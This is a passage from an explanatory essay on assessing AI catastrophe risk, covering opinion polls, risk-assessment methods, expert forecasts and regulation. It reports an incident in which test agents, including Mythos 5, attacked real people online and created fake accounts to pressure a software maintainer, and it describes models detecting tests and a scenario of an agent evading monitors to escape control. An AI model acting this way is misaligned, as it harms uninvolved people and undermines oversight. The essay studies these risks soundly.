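If the fear were a mass panic, opinion polls should show it. The table compares YouGov's surveys with those by Quinnipiac and by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. I take one of the YouGov surveys from a summary by MarketingProfs.

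| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, late 2024, via MarketingProfs | 1,110 US adults | The same | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
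| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The question's wording, and not only September's warnings, may explain the 73%, because it is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million may still be very concerned, because it would be so terrible. Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

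Repeated questions are a better guide to change. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026 concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Because these figures span three years, they can't show how much of the rise came from September's news, but they suggest that politics now affects how people answer.

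Few people who expect extinction treat it as a pressing issue. Among Jain's respondents, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off their list of the two most important issues. Only 6% put AI on that list, and about 2% of all respondents both did so and thought extinction likely. The other 4% or so must have had another concern about AI, perhaps jobs.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. This fits the psychological research on vivid and abstract dangers, but there are also simpler explanations. The question set no date, and a voter who expects extinction in 200 years can sensibly care more about this month's rent. Voters could also list only two issues. A minister could cite the 73% to show that the public is terrified or the 6% to show that it is indifferent, but she could not tell from either number whether to act.

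In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would move people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans a set of survey questions drawn from 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing from four messages the one that would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

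The method only ranks messages against one another, so the extinction messages may still have moved some people. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist was enough to lower the mental health score. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that seek to mobilise the public, and they consider extinction a real risk. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but these campaigners plan to use worries about jobs and children to win support for regulation that would also guard against extinction.

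A longer argument can have more effect than a slogan. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. They could match both answers for 89 of about 180 people. In that group, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range and the average rose by about six points, though 61% of people didn't change their answer.

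Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or they may have been easier to persuade. The survey doesn't show which, and it had no comparison group that heard a different speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, which probably explains why its initial estimates were so high. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

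### What therapists report

Fear can do harm even when few people feel it strongly. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Coleman (2026) reports that therapists are seeing more clients who are anxious about AI, a feeling that one therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls "techistential dread". Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that she now discusses such fears regularly, including with clients who don't work in technology, and that she had never seen "an existential threat like this".

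These reports are good evidence that some people are suffering, but almost no evidence of how many. Therapists see people who have sought help, and a therapist in Silicon Valley sees an unusual number whose work depends on AI. Clients may also mention AI because it is in the news, when a few years ago they would have talked about something else. Coleman expects the number of anxious clients to grow exponentially, but a few therapists' impressions can't establish what the number is now. Surveys using a questionnaire such as the AI Anxiety Scale would be a better start.

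It is also unclear what the clients fear. "Existential" can refer to the end of humanity, but a programmer who expects to lose her career may use the same word about her own life. Wilkes describes uncertainty about whether a new technology will increase opportunities or threaten human thriving, which covers both meanings. Retraining or unemployment pay might relieve a fear of losing work, but neither would do much for someone who expects everyone to die.

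The best argument for treating worry about AI catastrophe as an anxiety problem doesn't depend on the danger being small. A therapist can help a client sleep and work again without deciding whether the client is right about AI. A health service could pay for that treatment without deciding either, while another part of the government investigates the danger.

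## How can a catastrophe that has never happened be assessed?

Although no AI catastrophe has happened, investigators can study what would have to happen before one. Nuclear engineers do the same for reactor accidents by working out which pumps, valves and operators would have to fail together, and how often each fails. In this method, called *probabilistic risk assessment*, they trace the paths from a hazard to harm and estimate how likely and how severe the harm on each path would be.

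*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes using the method for AI but acknowledges that it needs substantial changes. Engineers know what a valve is for and have records of valves that stuck, whereas an AI system may behave differently in each new setting, and its inner workings are hard to see. The method has also traditionally focused on technical failures, but the harm from AI would depend heavily on how society responded.

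Suppose the minister who opened an inquiry asks her laboratory to assess loss of control in this way. The staff first describe a scenario precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened. They choose this one: by the end of 2035, an AI agent escapes its developer's control, and more than a million people die before anyone regains it. Four things would have to happen:

1. A developer builds an agent that could break out of a well-defended computer network and keep itself running elsewhere.
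2. The agent tries to do so, although nobody intended it to.
3. It gets past the safeguards and the people monitoring it.
4. People fail to regain control in time.

The laboratory has to estimate the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened. An agent that can break out of a well-defended network is probably also better than today's agents at getting past its monitors. If the staff estimated stage 3 from tests on today's agents, their figure would be too low.

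### What capability tests show

A capability test gives an AI system a task and records whether it succeeds. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling every five months, which bears directly on stage 1. At that rate, if a model can complete a one-hour task today, its successor in two years would complete a 28-hour task. The trend may not continue, and a test network may be easier to attack than a real one with active defenders.

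Tests can also show how quickly a dangerous ability spreads. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open model, and its developer can't recall the copies, so a safeguard that depends on one company controlling access now works for less time than it did.

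For stage 3, researchers can test safeguards in the laboratory. The UK government reports that every system AISI tested could still be made to break its rules in some way. But the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. These tests measure how well safeguards resist people who want to misuse a model, so they are only indirect evidence about whether monitoring would stop an agent from escaping.

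A model's success on a test is strong evidence that it can do something, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a set of commitments for developers, therefore asks testers to work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about would. It suggests at least 20 working days for most kinds of test.

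Another difficulty is that a model may notice it is being tested. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs. If that suspicion made the model behave better, the results would make it look safer than it is, but the finding doesn't prove that it did. Researchers could compare those runs with the other 15%, though the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the model may be less suspicious of easy tasks, which also give it fewer reasons to cheat.

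### What incidents add

Testers can only test for dangers they have thought of. In July 2026 AISI found a danger by accident. It had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and run it 122 times across several models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

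In the most serious case, which harmed nobody, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, according to AISI (2026).

The laboratory can't use 8% as its estimate for stage 2. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and all the runs used a single challenge. Attacking a software project is also a much smaller step than trying to escape for good. Still, the incident shows that an agent may attack people who have nothing to do with its task, so an estimate close to zero would be hard to defend.

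Investigators can then ask why it happened, which counting bad runs doesn't explain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the challenge in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated too, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, which suggests that it wasn't simply mistaken. Models from other companies gave similar results.

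This weakens one of Narayan's reassurances from September, that some models believed they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their experiments were simulations, so they can't show exactly how the model would treat real people, although the July incident did involve real people.

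The incident also showed that testing can itself be dangerous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after limiting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents originally had internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting that access makes the tests safer but may make them less realistic.

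### Multiplying the stages

Tests and incidents tell the laboratory something about the first three stages. For stage 4 it has little except judgement. Suppose that after all this work its specialists can say only that the probability of each stage is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying the four stages gives:

lowest total = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

highest total = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

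The answer is therefore between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 16. The top of the range is 625 times the bottom, because each stage multiplies the uncertainty by five.

The true value is at either end of the range only if all four stages are at the same extreme. If the staff treat every value between 0.1 and 0.5 as equally likely and the four uncertainties as unrelated, the overall probability averages 0.0081, or about 1 in 120. But the uncertainties may be related, since faster progress in AI, for instance, could make every stage more likely. If all four values rise and fall together, the average nearly doubles to about 0.016, or 1 in 64, so the laboratory should report which assumption it used along with the range.

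A range this wide is still useful. It rules out both the claim that the scenario is impossible and the claim that it is more likely than not, and an official who makes either claim can be asked which stage the laboratory got wrong. The range also helps the laboratory decide what to study next. If better tests showed that stage 1 had a probability of exactly 0.5, the range would shrink from 625-fold to 125-fold. Finding the exact probability of any other stage would narrow it just as much, so the laboratory should probably begin with whichever is cheapest to study.

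The minister can also compare policies without knowing the total probability. Monitoring that halves the probability of stage 3 halves the total, whatever its value, provided the monitoring doesn't affect the other stages. It is a better purchase than a measure that costs the same and cuts the probability of stage 4 by a tenth.

But the calculation covers only one route to one kind of catastrophe, and other routes would add to the risk. Describing a danger in more detail can also make it look smaller. If someone replaces stage 4, which has a probability of 0.5, with four smaller steps that each have a probability of 0.5, the total probability becomes eight times smaller, although the danger itself has not changed. The same caution applies to Narayan's remark about the logical steps between today's risks and an existential threat. A long list of steps makes extinction unlikely only if each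 step is still uncertain once the earlier ones have happened.

### What expert panels have estimated

Researchers have also asked specialists to estimate the total directly. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records of prediction) estimated various risks and tried to change each other's minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

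Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer was 5% when they asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It was 10% when they asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, although that can't be more likely, since it is only one of the ways the outcome could happen. Different researchers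 answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Most of the people invited didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried or interested.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) is based on a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the others' answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Under current trends, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With practical efforts to reduce the risks, five still had a chance above 10%, according to the University of Queensland (2026).

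Those figures are less alarming given the definition of a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. PPC Land quotes a panellist who thought the financial scale "severely flawed" because it could count the lost wages of people whom AI had put out of work, even if society gained overall. On that reading, two million people each losing a $50,000 salary for a year would reach the $100 billion threshold. Such unemployment would be serious, but it isn't what Coxon was warning about.

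The newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period being dead by its end, which today would mean more than 800 million people.

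The institute asked for separate estimates for two futures. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe related to AI:

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
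| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. An official who wants a single number also has to decide how likely each future is. If she gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, and ignores everything in between, the figure for 2100 is 4.4%.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. So on this question the public was less worried than the specialists, contrary to what the deficit model predicts.

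These numbers are hard to reconcile with the Delphi study. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 85%. The LEAP experts gave a lower probability to an event that could kill as few as 50 people, even over a period of nearly 25 years. Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Losses from a risk in the Delphi study could build up gradually, while the LEAP question was about a single event. Several of the 24 risks also overlap.

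Even careful organisers can get the wording wrong. An early LEAP question asked people to predict how others would judge AI progress, but the first report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after outside critics noticed.

None of these medians supports Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, although some individual experts would agree with him. The LEAP experts answered before the July incidents and the warnings of September, so their views may have changed since.

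### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates of extinction, and call these subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They ask what a forecaster could say to persuade a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents. An astronomer can count thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to work out how often a large one should occur. A forecaster of AI extinction has no similar past events or reliable theory to draw on, and can offer only a personal judgement.

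They think an expert survey measures how anxious its respondents are, even though it appears to measure a hazard. They write that the tournament's estimates mainly reflect "how much different samples of participants fret about AI".

A forecaster's record doesn't solve the problem either, because success at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and rare events are poor tests of skill. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore have an excellent record and still say 1% when the true risk is one in a million.

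They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They spend little time on reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. A government that limits what companies may build should be able to explain why, and a panel's estimate of, say, 3% is a weak explanation.

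One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader agreed that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but wanted policies that would also help if it were high.

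Defenders of forecasting add that a number at least makes a judgement clear enough to check, unlike the House of Lords committee's "highly unlikely". Some forecasts can also be scored fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the 2022 tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, says that questions that resolve in 2030 will show whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about long-term existential risks. This wouldn't prove that their estimates of extinction were right, but it would be better than having no record.

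A single probability of doom also doesn't tell a minister what any policy would achieve. Conditional questions are more useful for that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for example, people estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, first without any assumption and then assuming that AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza. An investigator can then test what AI enables non-experts to do and see which estimate applies, although the estimates themselves are still judgements.

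Argument alone seems to do little to bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged a long structured debate between 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI. When it asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical one. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from broader differences in worldview. This supports their claim that the evidence leaves much to personal belief. It is also a good reason to publish the two groups' answers separately, since an average of about 16% would describe almost nobody's opinion.

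Their objection applies most strongly to a survey that reports a median without reasons, and less to an estimate made in stages, where a critic can see which parts come from tests and which are guesses. They also accept forecasts of more ordinary milestones, such as the effects of AI on jobs. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI's effects would spread over decades and that governments should make society more resilient and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal. They opposed broad restrictions on AI, but the purpose of the minister's laboratory is to reduce uncertainty.

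### Limits and safety cases

The final step is to compare the result with a limit chosen in advance, because a laboratory that chose the limit afterwards could always find one that the system met. The limit can be an ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, rather than a probability of catastrophe. A test can detect such an ability well before anyone uses it to do harm.

A developer can then present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an AI agent, the developer might argue that it can't break out of its network, or that it could but monitoring would stop it in time. Capability tests can support the first argument, and failed attempts to evade the monitors can support the second. The developer must show that the danger is acceptable, so a lack of evidence counts against releasing the system.

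The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a model falls into this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, and they can show that they are doing so by following the code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, calls the code voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

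The procedure in that chapter is much the same as the minister's laboratory's. Developers write scenarios, model the paths to harm, test the system and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also requires that people have no clear path to regaining control.

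For each of the four risks, the developer sets measurable levels of capability in advance, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. It must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss some of what the model can do. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer must reduce it and assess it again before going ahead. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. American officials didn't set out such conditions before their swine flu campaign.

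The code sets demanding procedures, but each company decides which levels to use and how much risk is acceptable, as long as it explains its reasons. Its estimate can be a word such as "moderate", which would avoid the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor dislike but would also be difficult to prove wrong. It is therefore important that the AI Office checks the companies' reasoning. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that the Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones.

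California has turned the worry into a legal duty in a different way. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft analysed by the California Assembly set the casualty threshold at 100 people.

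The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Since January 2026, these developers have had to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarise the results of their assessments when they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Unlike the European code, the law doesn't require a developer to hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable. It relies mostly on disclosure, backed by fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature. A fine of that size is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue limit.

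A disaster that kills 51 people is millions of times smaller than extinction. A company could comply with California's definition by studying a cyberattack on a hospital, without ever considering whether humanity might permanently lose control of AI. The lower limit has an advantage, because smaller events are easier to investigate and may reveal the same failures that would lead to larger ones. But the law could miss some useful warnings. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most of these involve actual harm. Mythos 5's attack on the software project harmed nobody and happened during a test, so a similar attack at a Californian company probably wouldn't qualify.

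SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company tells the public that its model could not cause a catastrophe, California can ask what evidence it had for the claim.

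## How much evidence is enough to act?

A Californian AI company that plays down catastrophic risk may now have to show that its statement was reasonable. In 2024, several Californian members of Congress put the burden of proof on those who warned of such risks. In an open letter about an earlier state bill on the subject, they objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this letter beside Governor Newsom's veto message, in which he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

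If no harm has been demonstrated, an institution that treats AI catastrophe as a public fear can take that as a reason to reassure people, but one that treats it as a hazard first has to ask how thoroughly anyone has looked for harm.

### What a lack of evidence is worth

Suppose the park officer thinks there is a 10% chance that the pond has a thin patch. If she drills enough holes to have a 90% chance of finding a patch that exists, and finds none, the chance that there is one falls to about 1%. If she drills only enough to have a 10% chance of finding it, and finds none, the chance falls to about 9%. If she doesn't drill at all, it stays at 10%. In all three cases she can truthfully tell parents that she has no evidence of thin ice.

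The same is true of red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that testers often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources.

A good safety record can also be weak evidence. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Even if every flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 39% of the time.

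Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He is right, but this doesn't mean companies should have to prove their systems harmless, since science can't give such a guarantee for a new vaccine either. How much proof to ask for, and from whom, should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

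### False alarms and missed dangers

Officials can respond to a danger that would never have struck, which is a *false alarm*, or fail to respond to one that does strike, which is a *missed danger*. The American swine flu campaign was a false alarm, and British officials partly missed the danger of BSE. Officials who demand more proof before acting will raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangers, and only better evidence reduces both errors.

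A simple calculation shows where to set the standard. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, where a unit can be a billion pounds or anything else that measures both losses and precautions. A precaution would halve the probability of the catastrophe, which is p. On average, it therefore averts a loss of p × 0.5 × 1,000, or 500p. If the precaution costs C, it is worth taking when:

500p > C, or p > C / 500

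A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert. Here the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and the precaution works half the time, so it would avert 500 units on average. The threshold is therefore 0.2% if the precaution costs 1 unit and 2% if it costs 10.

The table compares these thresholds with the median estimates of AI extinction by 2100 from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

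| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | AI experts (3%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.2% | Take it | Take it |
| 10 units | 2% | Take it | Leave it |
| 20 units | 4% | Leave it | Leave it |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight, but this affects the decision only when the precaution costs 10 units. A minister who refuses the cheapest precaution because "the experts disagree" is therefore mistaken, unless she has her own reasons to think the probability is below 0.2%.

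She can use the same arithmetic to decide when to pay for more research. Suppose she thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right. Her average estimate is 1.69%, which is too low to justify the 10-unit precaution. If a study could tell her which group was right, she would have a 50% chance of learning that the figure was 3%, and she would then take the precaution for a net gain of 5 units. The study would therefore be worth up to 2.5 units to her. It would be worth nothing for deciding on the 1-unit precaution, since she should take that whichever group is right.

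At a threshold of 0.2%, 499 out of 500 precautions will prove unnecessary. An official who follows the rule perfectly may therefore spend most of her career responding to false alarms, which her critics will be able to cite.

The rule also depends on how well the precaution works, so an expensive policy that works can be a better choice than a cheap one that does almost nothing. If a 1-unit measure reduced the risk by only 1% of its current level, instead of halving it, it would avert 10 units and the threshold would rise to 10%.

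### Limits of the rule

The rule requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for AI catastrophe. The minister's laboratory could say only that its scenario had a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 16, a range that includes both the 0.2% and the 2% thresholds. Someone willing to act on an average would take the 1-unit precaution but not the 10-unit one, because the two averages, 0.8% and 1.6%, both fall between the thresholds. But someone who thinks the range itself is guesswork, as Narayanan and Kapoor might, has no reason to trust either average.

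The calculation also assumes that society could recover from the loss. Extinction would end all decisions, so there is a case for spending more than the calculation would justify on precautions that keep later choices open. A government could, for example, pause AI development and lift the pause after a year if the danger turns out to be small. But some precautions are hard to reverse, because agencies and companies build their work around them.

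Precautions can also cause harm, as the swine flu vaccine did, and that harm should be counted in their cost. Suppose the 1-unit precaution has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a separate loss of 300 units, perhaps because a less careful developer takes the lead. Its expected cost is then 4 units, and the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, which is too high for the superforecasters' median to justify the precaution.

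Very large losses cause a different problem. If the catastrophe meant a loss of a billion units instead of 1,000, a 10-unit precaution that halves the risk would be worth taking at a probability of 1 in 50 million. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from one a thousand times smaller, so anyone who describes a terrible enough outcome could demand almost any precaution. Physicists and their critics have argued about this kind of danger.

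### The Large Hadron Collider

Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some people feared that it would make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. People had raised safety questions about earlier accelerators, so CERN's managers asked a panel of independent experts to study the new one. The panel reported in 2003 that there was no conceivable threat. As the start approached, CERN commissioned a second review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008).

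They relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth, some with more energy than the collider can produce. The collider's two main detectors would each record about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions over their planned lifetime. The Earth has already survived more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> strikes by cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy, equal to about a hundred thousand complete runs of the experiment.

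The review discusses a gap in this argument. Anything a cosmic ray creates is moving fast and might fly through the Earth, while something made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore added other arguments. Theory predicts that a microscopic black hole would vanish almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably carry an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have left such black holes trapped in the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect. Even stable, uncharged black holes would have been trapped in very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, and astronomers can see that those stars have survived.

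CERN answered a public fear with physics that outsiders could check, but some of them found faults in how it presented the case. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, points out that the 2008 reviewers presented their work as a continuation of the 2003 report, although the 2003 panel had relied on black holes vanishing and the 2008 review depended on the cosmic-ray argument. It also criticizes a CERN committee for calling the result "proof". Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the analysis of dense stars on which the review relied.

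### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). But a calculation of this kind gives the probability of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then:

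P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The first half of the formula comes to almost exactly one in a billion and the second half to one in a million. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

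A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. They also describe a flaw in the safety case for an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, whose reviewers had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Even if particle collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived, so they would see the same evidence. The accelerator ran for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

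Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the end of the world would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and that the safety review should not be treated as final.

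Their conclusion depends on the number that is hardest to estimate, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the collider to destroy the Earth, several parts of physics would have to be wrong, all in a dangerous direction, so a critic could reasonably put that chance at one in a billion instead of near 0.15%. That would reduce the expected toll to less than a thousandth of one death. The formula only shows where the uncertainty is, but independent arguments can reduce it. If three unrelated safety arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million.

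Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this would end the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply doesn't apply to an AI agent escaping its developer's control, because people can describe the steps that would lead to an escape and test some of them.

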